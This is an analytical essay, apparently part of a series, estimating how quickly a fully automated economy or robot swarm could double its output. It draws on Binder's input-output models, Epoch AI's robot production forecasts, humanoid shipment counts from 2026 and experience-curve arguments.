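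The fastest-growing version of the American economy has a very different mix of industries from the real one. In Binder's results, machinery rises from 1.1 to 17.1 percent of output, construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. Robot manufacturing accounts for only 1.4 percent. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that today's economy would take several years to shift to this mix.

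### How the assumptions change the growth rate

Binder begins with free labour and then adds costs and delays one at a time. The result depends heavily on how many hours factories run, so he repeats the calculation for different levels of use. The table shows three levels: current operation, an "emergency" level with all plants running around the clock as in a wartime mobilisation, and a theoretical maximum with no downtime. Each entry gives the annual growth rate, followed by the doubling time.

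| Assumptions so far | Current use | Emergency use | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 1.38 (0.5 years) |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 year) | 1.20 (0.6 years) |
| New equipment and buildings take time | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.95 (0.7 years) |
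| People consume part of the output | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

Binder expects an automated economy to run between the last two levels, because robots could maintain machines quickly but equipment would still have to cool and cutting tools would still wear out. His main result is therefore a growth rate of 0.59 to 0.95 a year if all output is reinvested, so output would double about every 9 to 14 months. These rates compound continuously, so at 0.59 a year output grows by about 80 percent in a year.

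He repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser data, and the result was not peculiar to American industry. Leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures look unreliable, growth rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France. The average is 0.54, which gives a doubling time of 1.3 years.

#### Robots and computing

The central case assumes a $30,000 robot body that works almost continuously and replaces about four full-time workers. Data centres provide the computing to direct it. Binder uses Carlsmith's estimate that a computer performing 10¹⁵ operations a second could probably match a human brain. On that basis, one server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers.

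These costs reduce growth only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.79 a year at emergency use. If both robots and computing cost ten times as much, growth falls to 0.46 a year, a doubling time of 1.5 years. At those higher costs, the economy would take 2.1 years to double with factories running as they do now, and one year with no downtime.

By Binder's figures, growth would fall by about 40 percent if replacing a worker took ten times as much computing. That seems significant, although he later wrote that it was not, and the economy would still grow far faster than any does today. Carlsmith's range covers four orders of magnitude, so the computing needed could be much more than ten times the central estimate. At a hundred times, each server would replace only 1.3 workers.

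#### Mining and energy

As an economy grows, it has to use poorer ores and deeper wells. Binder represents this by raising the amount of equipment the mining industries need per dollar of output. At emergency use, doubling this requirement for all mining, including oil and gas, reduces growth from 0.79 to 0.70 a year. A fivefold increase reduces it to 0.50, and a tenfold one to 0.32.

Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would take only about 0.02 a year off the growth rate over the first few doublings of the economy's capital stock. Copper ore now contains about 0.5 percent copper, and Binder estimates that one doubling would bring the poorest ore in use down to 0.37 percent. Miners would then need about 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of metal as they do now. At ten times today's economy, they would need about 3.3 times as much, and ores would be approaching 0.1 percent, below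 which copper becomes far harder to extract. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

Oil is a bigger problem, since building four times today's capital stock would use up most of the remaining supply. An economy that switched to solar power with four hours of battery storage would grow at about 0.45 a year at projected 2030 costs, before accounting for construction delays. Binder's main range allows for the switch only through the doubled mining and fuel costs, which reduce growth much less, so the range is probably too high for an economy without fossil fuels.

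### Why delays matter more as growth speeds up

At today's growth rates, a two-year lag between committing materials to a factory and opening it adds about 10 percent to the cost of capital. In an economy that doubles every ten months, the same materials could more than quadruple in those two years if they went into equipment that started working at once.

Suppose that each unit of working capital produces a units of new capital a year, and that new capital starts working L years after it is produced. The capital that starts working today was therefore produced L years ago, by the smaller stock that existed then:

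> dK/dt = a × K(t − L)

If the stock grows exponentially, K(t) = e^(gt), so dK/dt = g × e^(gt). Substituting this into the equation and dividing both sides by e^(gt) gives

> g = a × e^(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides because the faster the growth, the more a given delay slows it. With no lag, g equals a. The next table shows the effect of a six-month lag.

| New capital per unit of capital per year (a) | Doubling time with no lag | Growth rate with a six-month lag | Doubling time with a six-month lag |
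|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 months | 0.70 | 11.8 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 2.65 | 3.1 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 5.7 | 6 weeks |

Making the equipment ten times as productive, from a = 1 to a = 10, raises growth less than fourfold. The next tenfold increase, to a = 100, only about doubles it. A swarm that doubles in weeks therefore needs faster construction and delivery as well as better machines.

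Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Builders add materials gradually, so the average lag between adding materials and finishing the factory is about half the construction time. Binder assumes a lag of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Each makes up about half of the capital, so the average lag is about 3.5 months.

The simple equation comes close to his detailed results. With a = 0.70 and a 3.5-month lag, it gives g = 0.59, the same as his model. With a = 1.20, it gives 0.92, while his model gives 0.95. For the solar economy, where a = 0.45, the same lag would reduce growth to about 0.40 a year, which means a doubling time of 1.7 years.

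Growth would also stay fast with longer delays. In a version of the model without the extra mining costs, lags of two years for buildings and six months for equipment still allow a growth rate of 0.46 a year, which doubles industry every 1.5 years.

### How much of the output goes back into growth

The last row of Binder's table uses a standard economic model of saving, the Ramsey model, in which a planner weighs consumption now against consumption later. The usual formula for the resulting growth rate is

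> actual growth = (g − ρ) ÷ θ

where ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is small, the planner reinvests a share of about 1/θ. Estimates of θ mostly lie between 1 and 2, which implies reinvesting between half and all of the output. With Binder's illustrative values, the doubling time increases from 1.2 to 2.2 years at emergency use, and from 9 months to 1.2 years with no downtime.

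Real economies reinvest much less. Binder notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the remaining fifth replaces worn-out capital. If owners of an automated economy put only a fifth of its surplus into growth, it would grow at roughly 12% a year and double in about six years.

Binder gives a good reason to expect a higher share. Building more factories makes little sense today because there are no workers to staff them, but in an automated economy the return on investment would be very high. Competition would push the share up further. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at 0.80 a year by reinvesting everything. If one did so and the other reinvested half, the first would produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. But if people thought a catastrophe was likely, ρ would be large and they would consume more now. The share reinvested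 therefore affects the doubling time at least as much as any of the engineering assumptions in the table.

### Objections to the calculation

#### Production methods would change

The model keeps every industry's 2017 methods and replaces only the workers. Binder considers this conservative, because American firms chose those methods to suit human workers and their wages, and methods suited to robots would allow faster growth.

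Assuming fixed methods can also make the estimate too optimistic. The model assumes a second copy of an industry works as well as the first, that good sites don't run short, and that expanding quickly causes no trouble. It also assumes robots can do every job at the estimated cost. Binder replies that a few tasks left to people would not matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before labour ran short. This requires that displaced workers can learn the remaining tasks, which may be the hardest.

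#### Dollars are not machines

The tables record purchases in dollars, and prices would change completely in an automated economy, but this matters less than it might seem. If each industry made a single uniform product, measuring steel in tonnes instead of dollars would change the numbers in the matrices but not the growth rate.

The model's main weakness is that it treats each industry's many products as interchangeable. A dollar of electronics counts the same whether it buys a cheap sensor or an advanced processor, so the model can miss a shortage of one crucial part. Finer tables have so far given slightly faster growth. With free labour, the estimate for the United States is 0.54 a year with 45 industries, 0.57 with 71 and 0.61 with 398. This suggests that averaging across products doesn't inflate the estimate, but even 398 categories are too broad to reveal a shortage of a single component.

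Input-output tables have a good record in forecasting. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, who developed them, used them to project American steel requirements for 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. But the economy he was forecasting changed far less than one in which machinery's share of output rises sixteenfold.

#### Chip plants may take too long to build

Robots and data centres need chips, so a shortage of chip-making equipment could slow the whole economy. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* points out that only one company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tons. The essay also argues that AI cannot skip physical testing. A chip goes through thousands of steps that interact in ways engineers don't fully understand,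 so they have to run real silicon wafers through the plant to find out why some chips fail.

The testing argument applies most strongly to new kinds of chip. A swarm copying an existing plant would already have a working process, though each new plant would still need test runs.

A long lead time also slows growth less if chips are a small part of the economy. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centres account for 0.5 percent of output and all electronics for 6.4 percent. Builders could order chip-making equipment earlier and in larger amounts. If a machine takes three years to deliver and the economy grows at 0.59 a year, they have to order for an economy almost six times as large as today's. Equipment that makes up 1 percent of the capital stock would then slow growth about as much as equipment that makes up 6 percent and arrives without delay. This would reduce the growth rate by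 roughly 5 percent.

This reply holds only if the supply of lithography machines can grow as fast as everything else. Otherwise, unless engineers found ways to use fewer advanced chips, the supply of these machines would limit growth, just as the supply of imported parts limits the growth of a lunar factory.

Binder's data cannot settle the matter because his capital figures cover only about 70 broad industries, and he assigns each of his 398 categories the average for its group. His calculation therefore uses the same ratio of equipment to output for chip plants as for the average electronics manufacturer, though chip plants almost certainly need much more equipment per dollar of output. The semiconductor objection seems to me the most serious objection to the one-year figure, at least for an economy whose AI runs on advanced chips.

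#### Somebody has to want the output

In an economy growing as fast as it can, industries buy nearly everything from one another, so growth can continue even though consumers would not buy twice as many cars every year. A steel mill sells to a machine builder, which sells to a mining company, which sells ore back to the mill. This can continue for as long as the owners want more industry.

Ordinary demand could absorb several doublings of physical output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, or at least three or four doublings. Growth beyond that would need another purpose, such as an arms race or expansion into space.

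The calculation gives a maximum growth rate, and owners or governments could choose to stay well below it. In his introduction to a repost of Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, Vasco Grilo fairly argues that Binder's work shows such explosive growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

### A 398-sector economy is not a compact swarm

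Binder's result is for an entire industrial economy with $34 trillion of capital, including highways, water systems and power grids, not for a compact swarm that someone could ship to the Moon or set up on a single site.

Every number in the model's matrices is a ratio, so an economy a millionth as large would grow at the same rate. Real equipment cannot be scaled down like that. A millionth of $34 trillion is $34 million, which would not buy even one of the lithography machines, let alone the rest of a chip plant. A small system would have to use simpler methods or import its most complicated parts, and either would change its growth rate.

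The calculation therefore gives a doubling time for the build-time formula but no seed mass. An economy that already has the right mix of industries needs about 3.3 doublings to grow tenfold, which takes roughly two and a half to four years if it reinvests all its output. Applying the same doubling time to NASA's 100-tonne seed would be a guess.

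## How long it would take to get there from today's factories

An economy run entirely by robots might double its output every year, but output would not double in the first year after AI became able to run it. Hardly any of the robots and automated factories would exist yet, so ordinary industry would have to build the first ones. Even if the new sector doubled rapidly, it would add little to total output until it was large.

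### A simple model of the changeover

In the simplest model that Binder uses, the ordinary economy invests a share s of its yearly output Y in the new robot-run sector, which starts with no capital. The sector's capital K grows through this investment and by copying itself at the von Neumann growth rate g:

> dK/dt = gK + sY

If Y stays constant, the solution is

> K = (sY ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Let κ be the dollars of capital that the old economy uses per dollar of annual output. The new sector has as much capital as the old economy when K = κY, which happens after

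> t = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + gκ ÷ s) years

With g = 0.6, the new sector on its own would double every 14 months. With κ = 3, its capital catches up with the old economy's after 6 years if s is 5 percent, and after 3.8 years if s is 20 percent. With s at 5 percent, the new sector has about 2 percent as much capital as the old economy after one year and 28 percent as much after four, so most of the growth comes in the last two years.

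The next table gives the catch-up time for other growth rates and levels of investment, with κ still at 3.

| Share of output invested | g = 0.3 (doubles in 2.3 years) | g = 0.6 (1.2 years) | g = 1.2 (7 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22.7 years | 12.5 years | 6.8 years |
| 5% | 9.8 years | 6.0 years | 3.6 years |
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 20% | 5.7 years | 3.8 years | 2.5 years |

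Binder treats 13 percent as a rough upper limit on s, because that is about the share of American output that now goes into buildings, equipment and other physical capital. Most of the rest is consumer goods and services, which a sector of robot factories could not use. The changeover would still happen with much less investment. Cutting investment fiftyfold, from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, only about doubles the time it takes.

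These times slightly overstate how long it would take to double output. To grow at a rate of 0.6 from its own production, the new sector must produce at least 60 cents of output a year per dollar of capital, so its κ is at most about 1.7. With that value, it matches the old economy's output after 5.1 years at 5 percent and 3.0 years at 20 percent.

### What today's industries could supply

The simple model assumes that investors can always buy what the new sector needs, but today's economy makes few machine tools, which limits how many they can buy. Binder's fuller model therefore tracks 71 American industries separately, each limited by the equipment it already has.

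In this model, a planner decides at every moment how much each industry produces and where new equipment goes, while people keep consuming what they do now. The planner's final goal makes little difference to the strategy. Over a long enough period, the quickest way to get more of any product, whether electricity or shoes, is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to that product near the end. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem.

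Industries grow at such different speeds that total output has no single doubling date. Binder uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, to measure the economy's size, since every industry needs energy. The table gives the number of years from full automation until utility output reaches each multiple of today's level.

| Assumptions | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current use of factories | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
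| Robots and computing cost money, current use | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing cost money, factories run around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Production of machinery and metals doubles within months because the United States makes little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity production takes longer to double because the country already generates a lot of it and power stations need a lot of capital. Later doublings are faster because the economy has by then built up the industries that make equipment.

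The table assumes that new equipment works immediately. If it takes half a year to start working, factories run around the clock and the economy reinvests half of its output, utilities take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. With a one-year lag and only 30 percent reinvested, the first doubling takes less than seven years. Reinvesting more than about 70 percent doesn't speed up growth, because the industries that make equipment can't expand any faster.

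Scrapping or converting existing buildings and machines would save a few months at most. People still need most of what those buildings and machines produce, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use as factory space.

The number of robots grows much faster than the electricity supply because it starts from almost nothing. If robots cost $30,000 each and factories run around the clock, the model projects 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder expects total production to take several years to double, and in his model the economy grows to many times its present size within a decade.

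Four years is a reasonable central estimate for roughly how long the first doubling of electricity would take if the economy is fully automated at the start. But the model assumes that robots can already do every job and build at full speed, and that a planner coordinates everything perfectly. In a real economy, investors might hesitate and the first automated building sites would probably go badly, so the changeover would take longer. The model also covers only 71 industries, so it is even less likely than Binder's larger one to reveal a shortage of one crucial product, such as chip-making equipment. However, companies might automate a good deal before AI can do everything, which would give the economy a head start.

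### How fast people could scale up robot production

The first robots have to come from factories that people run. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated how quickly those factories could expand if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It assumed human engineers, managers and workers throughout and mostly left aside robots that build robots, so the estimate covers how fast people could build the seed, before the swarm begins to copy itself.

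| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time of annual production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

Humanoids have the shortest doubling time, but Epoch AI considers their trend unreliable. Production started from a few hundred units, and most buyers have wanted them for research or publicity because the robots can do little useful work so far. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable because customers already use them for inspection and security.

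#### What wartime production shows

Epoch AI looked at wars for evidence of how fast production can grow when demand is urgent. The next table shows how many times larger annual production became each year, before and after the wartime shock.

| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
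| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 |

In the cases Epoch AI considers most comparable, the yearly growth factor rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its earlier value. For wheeled robots, that factor is now about 1.22. Multiplying it by 1.4 gives 1.71, a doubling time of about 16 months. Using this method, Epoch AI estimates doubling times of 10 to 16 months for the established types of robot and 5 to 8 months for four-legged ones.

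Robot production could grow faster or slower than this comparison suggests. A robot that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to its makers than any product in the table, so they could raise almost unlimited capital. But they might lack the power of a wartime government to order whole industries to change what they make. Even with that power, the United States took four years to build a full synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

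#### Factories and gearboxes

The first delay is building the factories. A Chinese company can build one in six to nine months if it hurries, but in most Western countries it takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant takes about six to ten months. Epoch AI estimates that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 workers to build the plants and then 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. These numbers are small relative to the world economy, so floor space and labour probably wouldn't hold production back for long.

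Parts could hold it back for longer. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings are plentiful, but humanoids also need precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and Epoch AI's reference design uses six:

> 3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

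The supply of cycloidal reducers, another type of reducer, sets the same limit of about 500,000 humanoids a year, because each humanoid in the design uses four and the world makes about 2 million a year. Both calculations assume that nobody else buys any reducers. The supply of torque sensors and precise position sensors would limit production at about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and the supply of servo motors at about 4.5 million.

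If most makers copied the elaborate hands of Tesla's Optimus, each robot might need three times as many reducers, and today's supply would be enough for fewer than 170,000 robots. But warehouse work doesn't need such hands, and good software can do a lot with a simple gripper. Reducers are also much easier to make than chips, because they need no clean room and their tolerances are in micrometres. Epoch AI thinks a surge in demand could increase reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

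It then supposes that the surge begins at the end of 2027 and estimates annual production three years later.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable by the end of 2030 | Plausible but harder |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

Epoch AI expects humanoid production of about 200,000 a year when the surge begins. To reach 5 to 10 million a year within three years, production would have to double every six to eight months, faster than Binder's whole automated economy would double. Robot makers could grow this fast because they would draw metal, power, chips and labour from a much larger economy. As robots became a large part of that economy, their growth would slow towards the rate at which mines and power stations could expand.

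### Robot production in late 2026

Humanoid robot production has grown quickly since Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, though the counts disagree. Worldwide shipments passed 22,000 in the first half of 2026, according to *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026). The Chinese company AgiBot says it shipped 9,700 of them. *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (Global Times) puts its market share at 43.1 percent, which implies a total of about 22,500. *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* (Global Times) cites another market research firm's estimate that AgiBot shipped about 8,400 and had a 44 percent share, which implies a total of about 19,000.

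The head of a Chinese industry body claims a much higher figure, with China alone shipping more than 40,000, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). The counts may define a humanoid differently. Unitree, another Chinese manufacturer, left out wheeled and other humanoid-like models when it announced in August that it had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids to date, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).

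The two market research totals amount to 38,000 to 45,000 robots a year. Growth from Epoch AI's figure of 16,000 for 2025 to that rate implies a doubling time of six to seven months, close to the earlier trend.

Company milestones that count total robots built can make growth look faster than it is. PrimeBOT, which sells small personal robots for about $3,000, went from 5,000 units built to 10,000 in two weeks. A factory making a steady 360 robots a day would do the same, but its next doubling would take four weeks and the one after that eight. Weekly output is a better measure because it has to keep rising for growth to be exponential.

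Production targets for humanoid robots are much higher than deliveries. China shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025 and expects to make more than 100,000 in 2026. The Chinese company UBTech opened a plant in September with a stated capacity of more than 10,000 a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH lance une usine de 10 000 robots humanoïdes* (2026).

Tesla has the most ambitious plans. In October 2026 it announced that its plant in Fremont, California, had begun making production-quality Optimus robots. The line is designed to make a million a year, and Tesla is building a plant in Texas for which it projects 10 million. iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* notes that these are planned capacities and that Tesla has not disclosed how many robots it makes now. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to reach 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. EconoTimes' *Tesla's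 Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* reports that in December he still put large-scale production in the fourth quarter of 2027.

Fremont also shows how fast a car maker can switch a production line to robots. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that the robot line stands where Tesla built its Model S and Model X cars until the spring, and that Tesla cleared the old line in 46 days. By October it had installed most of the equipment to build a million robots a year. Musk expects to need at least another year to reach that rate, so increasing production would take longer than clearing and refitting the space.

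The delay comes from the robot and its parts. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Optimus has about 10,000 components and that its output depends on whichever is hardest to get. Tesla finds the hands hardest to build. Chinese limits on rare-earth magnet exports are another difficulty, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). Epoch AI thinks today's reducer supply could support only half a million humanoids a year, even with simpler hands. Tesla can meet its target of a million Optimus robots a year only if its suppliers expand almost as fast as it does.

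Tesla also still has to make the robots useful. It plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 of them practise tasks to produce training data, which will take up much of its early output. It doesn't expect to deliver any robots to outside customers until around the end of 2027.

### Could production reach a billion a year?

Some writers expect a much faster expansion if AI far above human level directs it. In 2025, Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, looked at what the world's car factories could make. They produce about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each. If a robot weighs 80 kilograms and the factories can turn out half as much mass in robots as in cars, they could make

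> 90 million × 1,500 × 0.5 ÷ 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year

Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks converting the car factories might take less than five years. Without them, growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take about 17 years, even if production doubled every year. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than anything in history.

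A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up* expects production to reach a billion robots a year within about a year of such AI appearing, but calls these numbers wild guesses. The commenter argues that the AI would need far less practice than a human company. It could study everything car and robot makers have learned, spend a week planning how to refit existing factories, and have them making a million robots a year six months later. The commenter also notes that SpaceX seems to work several times faster than Blue Origin with similar technology, and expects AI to improve on the best human companies by at least as much.

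Growing from a million a year to a billion in the remaining six months would take ten doublings, or one every 18 days. No one builds factories nearly that fast. The forecast makes more sense if the AI converts thousands of existing factories at the same time, since no conversion would depend on another being finished first.

The parts would also have to arrive at the same time. A billion humanoids of Epoch AI's reference design would need 2,000 times today's output of planetary and cycloidal reducers. Todd cites an estimate that their batteries would take ten times the world's current lithium production. A reader of his post, who thinks the expansion would take 20 years, argues that the bottleneck is usually the layers of suppliers behind the final factory.

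Other commenters object that a robot has many more motors and joints than a car, so each kilogram takes more machine time, and that people would still want cars. Todd replies that converting half the car factories would still produce half a billion robots a year. That addresses the demand for cars but not the shortage of parts.

Fast growth is more plausible if the first robots can be crude. The commenter who predicts a billion a year suggests that a factory robot could stay plugged into the wall, wear out after a year and do some tasks at half speed. AI could also design robots with fewer scarce parts, or with wheels instead of legs. Such changes might remove the reducer limit, but engineers would still have to test whether the new designs worked and lasted.

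Wartime evidence doesn't support even the slower, human-run version of the forecast. The commenter thinks a mobilisation like the Second World War's could increase production tenfold every year, taking it from 10,000 to a billion in five years. The fastest growth in Epoch AI's table is a factor of 4.65 a year, for synthetic rubber. At that rate the same expansion would take seven and a half years, and no industry in the table grew that fast for long enough to become 100,000 times larger.

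Forethought argues that human workers taking instructions from AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, before robot factories take over. If so, the seed would be ready much sooner. But better instructions help most where labor limits output, and even skilled workers would still have to wait for parts, such as gearboxes, that haven't been made yet.

A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects a much slower build-up, taking 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots that are easy to repair. The speaker compares this to Waymo, whose driverless taxis basically work but will still take years to spread. This forecast seems reasonable if people stay in charge and demand grows normally. With very capable AI and urgent demand, Epoch AI's figure of millions of robots a year within three years seems achievable,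 but a billion in one year would require nearly every supplier to expand far faster than any industry has.

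## Whether copying gets faster as production grows

The calculations so far assume that a swarm's doubling time stays constant throughout the growth phase. But manufacturers usually get better at making things as they make more of them. If a swarm did too, each doubling would take less time than the one before, and a long growth phase could shrink by decades. Changing the size of the seed has a much smaller effect.

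Growth could also slow down. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, innovators use up the easy ideas, but a larger economy can explore more innovations. A constant doubling time assumes that effects like these cancel out. Binder holds technology fixed in his one-year estimate but expects that assumption to fail within a few doublings, when AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones.

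### What experience curves predict

An experience curve shows how the cost of a product falls as the total number ever made grows. Typically, each doubling of that total cuts the cost by about the same percentage. If it takes k doublings to halve the cost, then after n doublings

> cost = starting cost ÷ 2^(n/k)

Each doubling cuts the cost by 50 percent with k = 1, 21 percent with k = 3, and 13 percent with k = 5.

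Forethought applies this to robots. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories can make twice as many each year, so the growth rate doubles and the doubling time halves. Forethought collects figures from other sectors because there are no trustworthy data on robots.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost (k) |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
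| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Robots (ARK Invest, no raw data) | 1 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Moore's law (the growth in computing power per chip) | 0.2 |

From these figures, Forethought estimates that the number of robots will double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. It treats Moore's law as an outlier.

The last three rows, from Bloom and colleagues (2020), measure how much research it takes to raise productivity, while the other rows measure how much production it takes. This difference explains why Moore's law looks so much faster than the hardware row, which counts production. Bloom and colleagues found that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing steadily. At 2 percent growth, income doubles in about 35 years, during which research effort doubles 2.7 times, close to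 the table's figure of 3.

The difference matters little if research grows in step with production, as it might if a swarm built computers for AI researchers as fast as it built robots. If research grew more slowly, the whole-economy figure would be too optimistic.

### Adding up ever shorter doublings

Suppose the first k doublings take t₀ each, the next k take half as long, the next k a quarter as long, and so on. The total time is

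> k × t₀ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2 × k × t₀

The sum in brackets never exceeds 2, so all the doublings take at most 2kt₀, however many there are. If the first doubling takes a year, the limit is 2 years for k = 1, 6 years for k = 3 and 10 years for k = 5. If the doubling time stayed at a year, 60 doublings would take 60 years. If it shrank a little with every doubling instead of in steps, the limits would be about 4.8 years for k = 3 and 7.7 years for k = 5.

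A seed a thousand times heavier saves 10 of the 60 years needed at constant speed, while learning with k = 3 saves 54. With that much learning, a heavier seed saves almost no time, because it removes the last 10 of the 60 doublings, which would take about half an hour in total.

The first k doublings take half the total time, so the starting speed still matters a lot. If the first doubling took two years instead of one, all three limits would double.

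Half an hour is absurdly short for ten doublings, and Forethought's own extrapolation also reaches absurdly short times. It starts from the fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots built by 2025 and extends to a billion times as many, roughly the most Forethought thinks Earth could support. Over that range, the doubling time falls from one year to a few days in the conservative case, a few hours in the median case, and less than a second in the aggressive case, where k = 1.

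A doubling time of one year, divided by a billion, is about 0.03 seconds. Light travels about 9,500 kilometres in that time, less than the diameter of the Earth. The stock of robots would double before a signal could cross the planet, so copying has to stop getting faster at some point. Forethought itself suggests a limit of days or weeks, based on how fast animals reproduce.

Construction delays would make the doubling time level off well before it reached a few hours in the median case. By the lag equation for an automated economy, if costs fell a thousandfold but new equipment still took 3.5 months on average to start working, the doubling time would fall from a little over a year to about 19 days. Without the delay, it would fall to about nine hours.

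The next table shows how long 60 doublings take if the doubling time starts at one year and stops improving at some minimum.

| Shortest possible doubling time | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (no improvement) | 60 years | 60 years | 60 years |
| 6 months | 30.5 years | 31.5 years | 32.5 years |
| 1 month | 6.5 years | 9.6 years | 12.7 years |
| 1 week | 3.0 years | 6.7 years | 10.4 years |
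| No minimum | 2 years | 6 years | 10 years |

The rate of learning hardly affects how long growth takes if the doubling time can never fall below six months, but largely determines it if the doubling time can fall to a week. Learning has less effect over a shorter growth phase. With k = 3 and a minimum doubling time of one month, the 20 doublings from a 100-tonne seed to 100 million tonnes take 6.3 years instead of 20 years.

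### Faster growth with methods that already exist

In the third part of his series, Binder examines what engineers would actually change, which experience curves don't show. He considers only production methods that exist now or have existed. He still assumes that robots do all the work and factories run around the clock, and he also assumes that builders work as fast as the fastest projects on record, with no time lost to permits. Under these assumptions, an economy using 2017 production methods grows at 0.68 a year, doubling in about a year.

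#### Removing what exists only for people

Businesses spend a lot on offices, payroll and personnel departments, staff lunches and driver's cabs, none of which an automated economy needs. Binder goes through the tables row by row, removing items that serve only people and taking 10 percent off the cost of structures and vehicles that are more expensive because people use them.

These cuts raise growth to 0.88 a year, and the largest saving comes from office buildings. If new equipment worked as soon as it was built, similar cuts would raise growth from 0.79 to 1.15, so construction delays cancel almost half the gain. Binder trusts this step more than any of the others because offices are clearly unnecessary once the workers who used them are gone.

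#### Better management

A plant at the 90th percentile of productivity in its industry gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. AI could not close all of this gap, because some of it comes from location, pricing and errors in the data. Binder counts about a third of the gap as closable, the share that Bloom and colleagues (2019) linked to management, research, information technology and workers' education. Closing that much would make the average manufacturer roughly 12 percent more productive.

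Binder assumes that half of this improvement saves labour, and because labour is already cheap, that half adds little to growth. His estimate is far below Forethought's factor of two to four. It is better suited to an automated economy because it separates labour savings from equipment savings, although he has no direct evidence for the even split.

#### Equipment that wears out sooner

A machine that lasts 30 years is a sensible purchase at today's interest rates. But in an economy that doubles every year, output would grow more than a billionfold during the machine's life, and for most of that time the machine would contribute a negligible share. Owners would do better with a cheaper machine that wore out sooner and freed materials for growth.

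On its own, this change raises growth from 0.68 to a little under 0.85 a year, mostly because buildings become cheaper. The figure depends on how far designers can lighten each kind of equipment before it stops working, since foundations still have to carry their loads and power lines still have to carry their current. Binder took these limits from estimates by Anthropic's AI model Claude, which are not based on measurements, and he doubts that builders could reach all of them.

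#### More labour and fewer machines

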